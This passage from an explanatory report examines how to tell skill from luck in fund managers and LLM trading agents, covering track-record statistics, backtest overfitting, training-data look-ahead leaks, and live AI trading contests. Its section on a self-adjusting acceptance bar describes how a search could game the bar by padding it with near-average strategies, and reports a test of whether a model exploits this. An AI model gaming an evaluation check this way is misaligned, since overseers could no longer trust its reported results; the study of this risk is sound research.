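| Small companies | 246 | 24 (9.8%) | 15 |
| Companies of mixed size | 244 | 16 (6.6%) | 15 |

Ganti and colleagues emphasize the large-company funds, the only category that did worse than chance, and take the result as evidence of luck. The gap is too small to mean much, because even if funds' rankings were independent, the count would vary around 21 with a standard deviation of about four. They also report that no large-company fund stayed in the top quarter for all five years. Random rankings would produce this result more than half the time, since each of the 164 starting funds would have only a 0.4% chance of staying in the top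 quarter for four more years.

The test would also miss a moderate amount of skill. Suppose one fund in ten has a true yearly ratio of 0.5 relative to its peers and the rest have no advantage. The share staying in the top half for all five years would be about 7.4%, barely above 6.25%. A fund with that ratio beats its typical peer in only about 69% of years, so it will usually miss the top half at least once in five years.

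Shared investment styles affect the rankings even more. Of the small-company funds in the top half for 2016–2020, only 15% were in the top half again for 2021–2025, while 58% were in the bottom half. The rest had closed, merged or changed style. Independent luck would have split the funds that were still ranked about evenly, so it can't explain such a strong reversal. The likely cause is that shares in fast-growing companies did better in the first period and cheaper shares did better in the second. The scorecard ranks returns within each size category but doesn't adjust for other differences in style.

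The results therefore depend heavily on the years chosen. Among large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there through 2025, nearly double the 25% expected by chance. The share staying in the top quarter over three years was 29%, compared with zero in the previous edition. A jump that large in one year reflects which stocks were in favour more than managers' skill.

Persistence also varies elsewhere. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Europe Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 16% of stock funds stayed in the top half for five years, well above chance. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Canada Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, no more than a quarter of the top-quarter funds in most stock categories stayed in the top quarter over a second five-year period. American high-yield bond funds did better, with 47% of the top quarter repeating. Lasting differences in fees or credit risk could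 produce the same pattern as skill.

Barras and colleagues found more useful persistence when they chose funds by alpha instead of by return. Each year from 1980, they formed a portfolio of the funds whose alphas had the highest t-statistics, with a stricter cutoff in years when luck seemed to explain more of the winners. The portfolio earned an alpha of 1.45% a year through 2006, so past records contained some usable information.

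### Missing funds and backfilled returns

All these comparisons depend on which funds are in the database. A database that drops closed funds has survivorship bias, because funds are more likely to close after poor results. In the US scorecard, 23% of bottom-quarter stock funds closed or merged within the next five years, compared with 10% of top-quarter funds. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* reports that 66% of the active US funds holding large, fast-growing companies two decades ago have since closed.

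Studying only the funds that still exist can make unskilled managers look skilled. Suppose a group of managers has no skill, and the worst-performing quarter of them close after five years. The remaining managers will have an average measured Sharpe ratio of about 0.19, even though their true ratio is zero.

Backfill bias arises when a database adds returns from before a fund joined it. A company may start several funds with its own money, wait for results and open only the successful ones to the public, a practice known as incubation. If it incubates ten unskilled funds for three years and opens the best, that fund will open with a Sharpe ratio of about 0.9 on average. After three more years without skill, its six-year Sharpe ratio will still average about 0.44. Hedge fund databases are especially vulnerable because managers report voluntarily and can wait until they have a good record.

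Researchers can remove much of this bias by keeping funds that later closed in the sample and excluding returns from before a fund opened to the public. Fama and French included a fund only after it reached $5 million in assets, in 2006 dollars. They also repeated their tests for 1999–2006 using the dates funds received public ticker symbols, and the results hardly changed.

Missing monthly data is another source of bias. Before 1984, about 15% of funds in the main US database reported only yearly returns, and those funds earned 5.29 percentage points a year less than the others. Leaving them out raised the average return by 0.65 points. Kosowski et al. and Barras et al. both began their samples in 1975, so some of the skill they found in the early years may be due to this bias.

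### From backtest to later results

Backtested strategies give a different kind of evidence, because researchers can compare the returns that made a strategy attractive with its later returns. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) made this comparison in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* for 888 algorithms from Quantopian, a website where members of the public wrote and tested trading programs. Each algorithm had at least six months of results on prices from after its author finished it. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

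Six months is too short a test for this to prove that the backtests were worthless. If the algorithms' true yearly ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and every author ran a single honest backtest over four years, luck in the backtest and in the six months afterwards would still limit the explained share to about 6%. In the same study, the more backtests an author had run, the further later performance fell short, which is stronger evidence of overfitting.

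*Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2017) examined 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks had sold to clients. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live trading. A strategy whose ratio drops from 1 to 0.27 needs 37 years of returns instead of 2.7 to pass a 95% test.

Overfitting could contribute to such a fall, and so could trading costs higher than the backtest assumed or crowding, in which other traders adopt the same idea and compete away its returns. Suhonen and colleagues found that the most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. This favours overfitting over crowding as the explanation, because complex rules give researchers more settings to adjust, and simple rules should be easier for competitors to copy. The most complex strategies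 may also have cost more to trade, which could account for part of the gap.

Published research offers a way to separate overfitting from crowding. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 characteristics that academics had used to predict stock returns. Compared with the original study period, average returns were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

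McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% decline before publication as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, because few investors would have known about a predictor by then. They attribute the further decline of 32 percentage points after publication to investors who learned of the predictor from the research. Predictors held up better when they relied on stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, which also suggests crowding. The study measured returns before trading costs, so those costs can't explain the decline, but they reduce what an investor could keep. The 26% limit also fits Chen's conclusion that most published predictors were real.

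Overfitting therefore seems to affect published predictors much less than it affects the bank strategies. The comparison is rough, because one study measured average returns and the other measured Sharpe ratios. Banks also choose which strategies to sell partly by how attractive their backtests look.

### Traders who need only months

At the other extreme, high-frequency trading firms use automated systems to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and often hold positions only briefly. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2019) studied such firms in the Swedish stock market. Successful firms can have Sharpe ratios far above those of ordinary funds. At a measured ratio of 4, the minimum track record length is about two months of daily returns. Five months would give 80% power if the true ratio were 4. By Grinold's law, a trader with a skill of 0.05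 per bet needs 6,400 independent bets a year, or about 25 per trading day, to reach that ratio.

Baron and colleagues also found that differences in performance between firms were large and persistent, and that the fastest firms tended to earn the most. When a firm upgraded its connection to the exchange and moved up the speed ranking, its trading results improved. This evidence about the source of the profits makes skill much more believable than a high ratio alone would.

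A short record still can't rule out rare losses. If a firm trades for two months, or about 43 trading days, without a disaster, the rule of three only limits the chance of one to about 7% a day. A firm's trading revenue also doesn't subtract much of its spending on computers and connections, so the ratio for its trades can be higher than the ratio its owners earn.

### Where theory and evidence part

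The theory predicts well how hard it is to detect skill in an individual fund. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou's simulations use a volatility of about 7.3% a year for the part of a fund's return that its benchmarks don't explain. A manager with a true alpha of 2% a year then has a yearly ratio of 0.27 and needs 36 years of returns for an even chance of passing a one-sided 5% test. An 80% chance takes 82 years. The average fund in their data had 15 years of returns, and with a record that long this manager would have a 28% chance of passing.

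The theory's assumptions that managers' results are independent and that their skill is constant fit the records less well. The reversal among small-company funds shows that a change in style can affect a whole group at once. Studying more funds of the same kind, or a longer calm period, would not reveal this. The decline after inflows suggests that a good record can weaken the skill that produced it, by attracting more money than the manager can invest equally well.

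Losses are also more predictable than a test against zero alpha implies, because a manager without stock-picking skill is expected to have a negative alpha after fees. This helps explain why researchers find many more bad funds than good ones. An investor can know the fee in advance, but would need decades of returns to measure a stock-picking advantage of the same size.

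## Tests of AI traders on past markets

A fund manager may need decades to build a record that shows modest skill. An AI trader, a program in which a language model decides what to buy and sell without a person approving each trade, can be tested on twenty years of past prices in days. But such a backtest often isn't a fair substitute for live trading, because the model's training data may include what happened in those years.

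### When the usable record begins

A language model learns from text, including financial news, market commentary and company histories, that ends at a date called its training cutoff. In a backtest on 2022 data, a model with a 2026 cutoff could buy a share because its training text included the later rise in price. When information from after the decision date reaches the trader, it is called a look-ahead leak. The trading record is free of this kind of leak only from the cutoff onward.

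Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested how much language models had memorized about past stock prices. Wang named a stock and a 20-day window and asked each model, without giving it any data, how the price had moved. For 2022, guesses by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves and got the direction right 75% of the time. For windows after the model's training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.55. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.52 for 2022, while Meta's much smaller Llama 3.2 3B had memorized almost nothing.

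A correlation of 0.69 is very high for a trader. A dozen independent bets a year at that level would give a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 2.4 under Grinold's law, though the law works best for small correlations. Such a trader would have an even chance of passing a 95% test after about six months of backtest, even if it had no ability to predict anything.

Starting the record at the cutoff leaves very little data, and each new model needs a new record. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a cutoff of June 2026 and Wang's data end on 11 November, so its record is about four and a half months long. A trader needs a measured ratio of about 2.7 to pass over that period. Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest of Wang's six models, has the longest record after its cutoff, at nearly three years. As Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, the cutoff is also reported by the developer, and outsiders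 can't easily check it.

Researchers can use older data if they hide the stock names and dates. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for Chinese stocks and asked ten language models to identify the companies. With five guesses per stock, the best model succeeded only 10.2% of the time. No model identified both the stock and the approximate date in more than 1.5% of cases. When real names were visible, one model's explanation for a purchase included a price jump on 18 October that was not in its data, but when the names were hidden, its explanation included only recent returns and volatility.

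However, memory doesn't necessarily improve trading. Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better with real names than without them, and that models shown real names when trading mainly held more stock. When Zhu and colleagues tested one model under all the masking conditions, hiding names and dates changed the median return by less than half a percentage point. Researchers can't count on this, because the same memory might help more with another model or prompt.

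News can also leak future information into a backtest, even when the model has memorized none of it. Companies often report earnings a few minutes after the market closes. If a backtest matches headlines to prices by calendar date, the trader can see that news and still buy at that afternoon's price. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.067% when it received each headline only after publication and traded at the next opening price.

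### Ninety-one runs in three markets

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays three periods of the US stock market: the rise of 2026 up to November, the slow fall of 2022 and the crash and rebound of 2020. Every fifth trading day, the model receives prices, indicators and recent headlines for 56 large companies and replies with orders. It starts with $100,000, can hold up to ten stocks and pays trading costs. It can't borrow or bet on falling prices. Six models from four developers completed 91 runs, some with real names and some without. The returns from runs with hidden names were:

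| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Worst to best model (average of its runs) | −0.6% to +8.1% | −8.4% to +1.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| All 56 stocks in equal amounts | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Models' average share of money in stocks | 57% | 44% | 49% |

All six models lost less than the index fund in 2022, when the market fell. They held more than half of their money in cash (last row of the table), which explains the smaller losses more simply than skill does. In 2020 they moved between stocks and cash at the wrong times. They had 69% in stocks at the peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

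To separate stock picking from such exposures, Wang regressed each run's daily returns on the market, company size, growth stocks and recent winners. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic was 1.79 in absolute value. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return. (For this figure, Wang adds up the sizes of all the parts of the return, ignoring their signs, and takes the share that comes from exposures.)

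A single run was very unlikely to produce a significant alpha. The typical standard error was 7.2% a year, so an alpha had to reach about 14% a year to be significant. A trader with a true alpha of 5% a year and equally noisy returns would need 5.6 years for an even chance of passing a one-sided test and nearly 13 years for an 80% chance.

The average over all runs is much stronger evidence, but the 91 runs count as far fewer than 91 independent records. If they had been independent and the traders had no skill, about four or five runs would be expected to be significant by luck, and the chance that none would be significant was about 1%. The runs cover only 18 combinations of model and period, and all the runs in a period face the same market. Wang calculated the interval for the average by resampling those 18 combinations.

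The benchmark is also narrow. The largest models it tested were mid-size commercial ones, which worked from a single prompt without tools or long-term memory. The 56 companies are among today's largest, which is why holding all of them beat the index so easily in 2020. A trader with better information, or one that trades small companies, might do better.

### The same model, run twice

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can trade the same year differently each time. Two runs of one model that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a test, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In rta-bench-1, the seed only determines the code names that hide the stocks. Repeating a run with the same seed gave a difference of 5.4 points, so most of the variation probably comes from the model's answers. (Small changes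 to the benchmark's software between some runs may also have contributed.)

If final returns are roughly normal, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of 4.6 points for a single run. The 8.7-point gap between the best and worst models in 2026 therefore doesn't clearly rank them. Three of the six models had only one run each with hidden names in that period, and the best and worst of three identical models with one run each would differ by about 8 points by chance.

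More runs reduce this noise. With ten runs per model, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 2 points, compared with 6.5 for one run each. But all ten runs use the same market period, so they don't show how the model would have done in a different year. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting uncertainty from the model's random choices separately from uncertainty from the market.

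The uncertainty about the market is large. Across the 26 leaderboard entries that Wang started with, the median 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was 3.9 wide. The rule that the standard error is 1/√Y gives almost the same width for a one-year record, 2 × 1.96 = 3.92. An AI trader with a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.5 after one year could therefore have a true ratio anywhere from about −0.5 to 3.5.

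### Judging each decision

A run produces only one yearly return but about a hundred buys and sells. Wang scored each trade by how the stock did against the index over the following days, then replaced the stock with a random one from the same sector on the same day. Repeating the replacement 1,000 times shows how the run's average score ranks among random choices. A trader with no skill should rank at the 50th percentile on average.

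The 91 runs had an average rank of 54. Seven were above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, compared with the four to five expected in each group by luck alone. Differences of two runs are well within ordinary variation, although Wang describes the spread as wider than expected by chance.

Across all 9,101 decisions, the average five-day result was −0.10% (95% interval: −0.30% to 0.09%). The stocks the models sold went on to beat the index by 0.32%. After twenty days, the stocks they bought were 1.01% ahead of the index and the stocks they sold were 0.94% ahead, so the models gained almost nothing by choosing between them.

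Comparing a purchase with random substitutes from the same date and sector cancels out the luck they share, as comparing two correlated traders does, and leaves only the choice of stock. This is the method's main advantage over waiting for returns. It also doesn't require returns to be normally distributed, and it can show whether a trader's buying or selling is at fault.

This method can't create more independent bets than the trader made, so Grinold's law limits it just as it limits a test of returns. Pooling many runs helps, but the runs often trade the same stocks on the same days, so they aren't fully independent. The pooled interval still includes an average gain of 0.09% per five-day decision, or about 4.5% a year for a trader who replaces the whole portfolio every week.

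Wang used the same records to find out what the models were trading on. All five models that traded actively preferred stocks with good news, but the benchmark's news score had a correlation of only 0.004 with returns over the next five days. In a separate test with two models, removing the headlines changed the return by −0.3 points per period (interval −3.4 to +2.7). The headlines had no visible benefit, though they could have added up to 3.4 points within that interval.

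### Logging every strategy

Some language models design strategies instead of choosing each trade, and a model can easily test a hundred strategies before anyone sees a result. Gencay's system logs every strategy it evaluates, and Gencay used the number of strategies logged to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR). The model could combine only approved indicators, none of which contained future prices.

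In one search, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 designed strategies for large US stocks using prices from 2017 to 2021. The best of 102 trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. The benchmark for 102 trials was 1.21, so the strategy's DSR was 0.86, below the required 0.95. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio dropped to 0.18. A search by Claude Sonnet 5 found a strategy with a ratio of 0.44, which later fell to −0.33.

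GPT-4.1's strategy failed the DSR test partly because the test is stricter than its stated confidence level. The strategy's t-statistic over five years was about 3.8, which the best of 102 independent useless strategies would reach less than 1% of the time. It would therefore have passed Harvey and Liu's adjustment. The later result supports the rejection but isn't conclusive, because the interval from four years of data runs from −0.80 to 1.14.

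Five shorter searches found the same type of strategy. All five strategies made money from 2022 to 2025, with ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but failed the DSR. Simply holding the stocks gave a ratio of 0.60 over those years, so the profits are poor evidence of skill.

Some investments did pass Gencay's tests. With data on 39 exchange-traded funds from 2017 to 2025, an S&P 500 fund had a ratio of 0.85 (interval 0.24 to 1.53), and an equal holding of all 39 funds had a ratio of 0.71 (interval 0.07 to 1.46). Both intervals exclude zero. A portfolio with random weights gained 23% over the same nine years but failed. Gencay's own rules for trading gold also failed, losing 13% while gold gained 257%.

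Gencay also deliberately included a strategy that could see the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the later period, with a DSR of 1.00. The DSR measures whether luck could explain a result, and luck clearly couldn't explain this one. Testing on later data didn't expose the cheating because the strategy could see the next day's returns there too. A Sharpe ratio of 35 is suspicious, but a subtler leak that raised the ratio to 2 could pass the same tests and look believable. An AI trader that remembers past prices can have the same problem, so a high DSR is little evidence of skill until the researcher has ruled out leaks.

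### A bar that the search can lower

A later study, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), applied the correction during the search. After each trial, the system recalculated the bar, which is the expected maximum for the trials so far. It accepted a new strategy only if that strategy beat both the bar and every earlier strategy.

This creates a loophole. A mediocre trial near the average reduces the spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios, and this usually outweighs the increase in the factor for their number. For N trials so far, one more exactly average trial changes the bar by a fraction of roughly

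−(1 ÷ 2N) × (1 − 1 ÷ ln N)

which is negative once there are three or more trials.

Suppose 30 trials have ratios with a standard deviation of 0.5. The factor is 2.07 and the bar is 1.04, so a strategy with a ratio of 0.9 fails. Adding 30 exactly average strategies raises the factor to 2.35 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.35, so the bar falls to 0.82 and the same strategy passes.

Gençay confirmed the effect by adding 30 near-average strategies to records of real searches, which lowered the bar by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for the spread reduced the drop to 0.05, and never letting the bar fall removed it.

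There is little evidence that a model would learn to exploit the loophole. When GPT-4.1 was shown the bar, 69% of its strategies were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it wasn't. With a bar that could only rise, the share was 64%. Gençay predicted differences in this direction, but each figure comes from only three searches. A model trained for many rounds against such a bar might learn to exploit the loophole more thoroughly, but the study didn't test this.

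All 16 searches without the bar ended with a strategy, while 36 of the 37 with it ended with a report that nothing was good enough. The one strategy that passed the bar later had a ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. Every other interval in the study also included zero. The intervals typically extended 0.9 to each side, and Gençay didn't plant any strategy with real skill, so the study can't show how many good strategies the bar would reject.

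About 100 trials in these searches amounted to only six to eight independent streams of returns, so Gençay regards a bar based on the full count as cautious. That may overstate how cautious it is, because overlap among the trials also lowers the bar by reducing the spread of their results.

### AI traders that beat an index

Zhu and colleagues reported better returns when they let ten language models trade the 300 stocks of a major Chinese index from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. Five of the ten beat the index's 36.9% gain. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus did best, with a gain of 85.3% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.13.

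Even the best result, Qwen's, is weak evidence of skill. Its ratio was 0.48 a year when measured against the index instead of the risk-free rate, which gives a t-statistic of 0.7 over 2.3 years. The best of ten independent traders with no skill would average a ratio of about 1.0 over the same period.

Zhu and colleagues also divided each model's return into a part common to all the stocks, a part from nine styles such as momentum and volatility, and a remainder from choosing individual stocks. All ten models gained from their styles, by 12 to 29 percentage points. Nine of the ten lost from stock selection:

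| Model | Common part | Styles | Stock selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

The four models with the worst selection results also traded the most. This agrees with Wang's finding on US stocks, although the data, models and methods differed. The models in the Chinese test had only prices and trading volumes, so the test can't show what they might do with news or company accounts.

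### Twenty years instead of six months

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) retested two published AI traders, FinMem and FinAgent, over a much longer period. Their framework, FINSABER, covers 2004 to 2024 and more than 100 stocks, including companies that later left the market.

FinMem's developers reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla shares over six months. The standard error of a six-month ratio is 1.4, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 5.4. Li and colleagues repeated the test for the same months and got 0.93 with one OpenAI model and 0.40 with another. According to Xu and colleagues, FinMem's developers also chose one of its settings because it gave the highest return in the test period.

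In a two-decade test on stocks picked at random from the S&P 500, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. FinAgent's best result was on recent winners, where it earned 14.0% a year against 9.9% for buying and holding. Its Sharpe ratio on those stocks was lower, at 0.10 against 0.38, because its returns varied more between periods and stocks. Its alpha on them was 6.6% a year, with a p-value of 0.35.

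FINSABER doesn't remove the models' memory of those years. Li and colleagues argue that memory could only have helped the AI traders, which makes their poor results more convincing. This is plausible but not certain, since familiar company names can lead a model to make bad trades. A good result from the same test would have been much harder to interpret. The traders also used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the study provides little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

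### What a twelve-month test can detect

Most published tests of AI traders are far shorter than FINSABER's. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which included a trading test. The median test length was 12 months among the 69 papers that reported it, and about a quarter of those tests lasted six months or less.

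At a 5% false alarm rate, tests of this kind require the following yearly Sharpe ratios:

| Length of test | Measured ratio needed, one trader | True ratio for 80% power, one trader | Measured ratio needed, best of 10 | Measured ratio needed, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 12 months | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 36 months | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

A 12-month test can reliably detect a true Sharpe ratio only if it is about 2.5 or higher, six times the stock market's long-run figure. Thirteen papers in the audit gave a usable Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2.0. Over 12 months, a ratio of 2.0 passes if it comes from a single attempt but fails if it is the best of three independent attempts.

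Few papers give enough information to make that adjustment. Seven of the 75 (9%) reported a result adjusted for multiple tests. Another 23 reported a number of trials, but in 13 of these the trials were repeats of one setup with different random seeds. Those repeats show how much results vary between runs, but not how many strategies the researchers tried.

Leaks and trading costs weaken the evidence further. Only 21 of the 75 papers (28%) tested after the training cutoff, traded live or used a model trained only on text from before the test. Half deducted no trading costs. Xu and colleagues cite a repeat of one AI trader's test in which costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. That raises the minimum track record length from about 15 years to 56. Assumptions about how orders are filled can also change rankings. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue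 (2026) ran twelve-step tests on artificial prices and found that adding delays and costs left little agreement between the old and new rankings in volatile markets.

Zhang drew the audit's papers from a private collection instead of a systematic search, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Language models coded the papers. A script checked that every supporting quotation was real, but not whether the judgement based on it was right, and a second round of coding covered only 18 papers. For 29 papers, Zhang couldn't tell whether the test came before or after the training cutoff.

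Zhang also builds and sells research tools for this field, so has a commercial interest in showing that current practice is poor. However, Zhang fixed the hypotheses in advance, published the data and reported that three of the five predictions had failed, including one that fewer papers would disclose their number of trials. Xu and colleagues, university researchers, reached similar conclusions from a hand-picked sample of 18 studies. They found no adjustment for multiple tests in any of them, and in eight of the ten with usable dates, the longest continuous test lasted less than a year.

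## AI traders in live markets

Live trading avoids look-ahead leaks, but the record grows by only one day at a time, and few organisers have waited much longer than 50 trading days. To pass at 95% against a true ratio of zero, a trader in a test of d trading days needs a measured yearly Sharpe ratio of

1.645 × √(252 ÷ d)

This is 5.3 for 24 days, 3.7 for 50 days and 1.6 for a year. Cryptocurrency markets never close, so 365 replaces 252 there.

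### Alpha Arena

In October 2025, the startup Nof1 launched Alpha Arena, the best-known live contest. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, six leading models each received $10,000 of real money to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts follow a coin's price and let traders bet on a rise or a fall with borrowed money. Every two to three minutes, each model received prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news, and replied with orders.

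According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), the season lasted 17 days and only two models made a profit. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9%. Published figures for the other four differ. Sina reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, but balances from Nof1's founder Jay Azhang, published in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, imply a loss of 42%. GPT-5 lost the most in both accounts, 63% in Sina's and 59% in ForkLog's.

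Over 17 days, a single trader needs an annualized Sharpe ratio of 7.6 to pass, and the best of six independent traders needs about 11. Qwen's gain would give a ratio of 7.6 only if its volatility was below 63% a year. Its volatility was almost certainly far higher, because it must have lost at least 39% in the final week or so. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) reports that Qwen had more than doubled its money by about 27 October.

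Ross also simulated random trading in the same coins with similar leverage. About 10% of the random traders did as well as the best model had done by the middle of the season. With six independent random traders, there is a 47% chance that at least one does that well.

A high Sharpe ratio over a few days is weak evidence of skill, as an example in Nof1's post shows. After 56 hours, Claude's account was up 23%, and the prompt gave its Sharpe ratio as 0.026. That figure appears to be per call. If so, it equals a yearly ratio of 11 to 13, but the t-statistic is only about 1. Claude finished the season with a loss. Nof1 had warned that early successes might be luck, and listed the short test and small sample among the season's flaws.

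Season 1.5 began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that track American technology shares in four contests. Each model had $10,000 per contest, for a total of $320,000. One contest imposed strict loss limits, one showed the models their rivals' results, one allowed high leverage and one had no special conditions. According to a Bloomberg report in ThinkAdvisor (2026), six of the 32 results were profitable and the models together lost about a third of the money. The best result was a 34.6% gain by xAI's Grok 4.20 in the contest that showed rivals' results. Across all four contests, it gained 12.1%.

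Frequent trading probably explains some of the losses, since each trade has a cost. Grok made 158 trades in the contest it won, while Qwen made 1,418. Qwen had made only 43 in the whole first season. Nof1 plans longer runs and a comparison with buying and holding for Season 2, which had not started as of late November 2026.

### Live prices and simulated money

Academic researchers have mostly tested AI traders by simulating trades at live prices. *Time Travel is Cheating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepFund, which tested nine models on market data from after their training cutoffs. The test covered five US stocks over 24 trading days, according to *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

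The slides *Going Live with DeepFund for Real-Time Fund Investment Benchmarking* (2025) report that only Grok 3 made money, gaining 1.1%. That gain would pass the test only if Grok's volatility was below about 2% a year, even before subtracting interest. Half the models beat the S&P 500, but the live trial included the crash that followed the US tariff announcements of April 2025. One cautious model kept about 60% of its money in cash, which would beat a falling index without any skill at picking stocks.

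*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The models divided simulated money among 15 large US stocks and cash, and separately among contracts on Polymarket, where people bet on real-world events. All 21 made money in stocks, with Sharpe ratios from 0.60 to 2.64. None reached the 3.7 that even a single trader would need to distinguish skill from luck over that period.

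The stock results are also too close together to be 21 independent records. The ratios had a standard deviation of 0.63, but luck alone would give independent records a standard deviation of about 2.2, the standard error of one 50-day ratio. Luck could still produce the observed spread if the models' returns had a correlation of about 0.92, which is plausible for portfolios of the same 15 stocks. The ranking may therefore contain no information about skill.

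On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 models lost money. GPT-4.1, the best model in stocks, lost 34%. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the models' ratios in the two markets and concluded that success in one doesn't carry over to the other. The data can't support that conclusion. If each model had the same true ratio in both markets, and these ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 across models, the measured ratios would still have an expected correlation of only about 0.2. With 21 models, its standard error would also be about 0.2.

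Yu and colleagues also tested whether the models were guessing, by calculating what each would have earned with its positions from several days earlier. On Polymarket, old positions did about 2% worse than current ones. In stocks, two-day-old positions did very slightly better, so the stock test gives little evidence that the models' latest decisions helped.

Agent Market Arena makes the boldest claim of profit. Qian and colleagues ran four agent designs, each with five models, on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies from 1 August to 30 September 2025, and concluded that the agents "consistently outperform" buying and holding. Their best result was a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla shares, from a design called InvestorAgent running GPT-4.1.

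That ratio is significantly above zero, but so is the ratio of 6.00 from simply holding Tesla. If the agent's returns had a correlation of 0.9 with Tesla's, the standard error of the difference between the two ratios would be about 1.1, more than twice the difference itself. The agent also earned less than holding Tesla would have, 40.8% against 46.9%.

The full results contradict the claim. Of the 80 combinations of design, model and asset, 23 earned more than holding the asset, and 16 of those were on BioMarin, the one asset that fell. Ten of the 23 came from a single design, HedgeFundAgent, whose return on each asset was the same with all five models, so those ten results amount to two separate records. The return formula also doesn't deduct trading costs.

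The ratios needed in each test, at a 5% false alarm rate, are:

| Test | Length | Results compared | Needed for one trader | Needed for the best | Best reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, Season 1 | 17 days | 6 | 7.6 | 11.1 | none |
| Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 | 14 days | 32 | 8.4 | 15.0 | none |
| DeepFund | 24 trading days | 9 | 5.3 | 8.2 | none |
| LiveTradeBench, stocks | 50 trading days | 21 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.64 |
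| Agent Market Arena, Tesla | 42 trading days | 20 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 6.47 |

The figures for the best result assume that entrants trade independently, so they are too high where models traded alike. Even with lower figures, the winners' records would not show skill, because LiveTradeBench's best model fails the test even when judged as the only trader, and Agent Market Arena's best model did not clearly beat holding Tesla stock.

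Contests designed to keep running may produce longer records. Qian and colleagues intend to run Agent Market Arena indefinitely. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* introduces a platform at the University of Hong Kong's business school on which agents from ten model families trade currencies under identical conditions. Even after a year, the best of ten entrants would need a ratio of 2.6 to distinguish its skill from luck.

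### Two fleets of trading agents

Contests have few entrants, but companies that let customers create their own agents can observe thousands. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report on two such fleets that their company, DX Research Group, operated:

| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August |
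| Length | 21 days | 69 days |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599, about 100 active at once |
| Money | real, 4,984 ether deposited | mostly simulated, $10,000 each |
| Market | 12 joke cryptocurrencies | about 100 perpetual futures |
| Main model | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.7-Plus |

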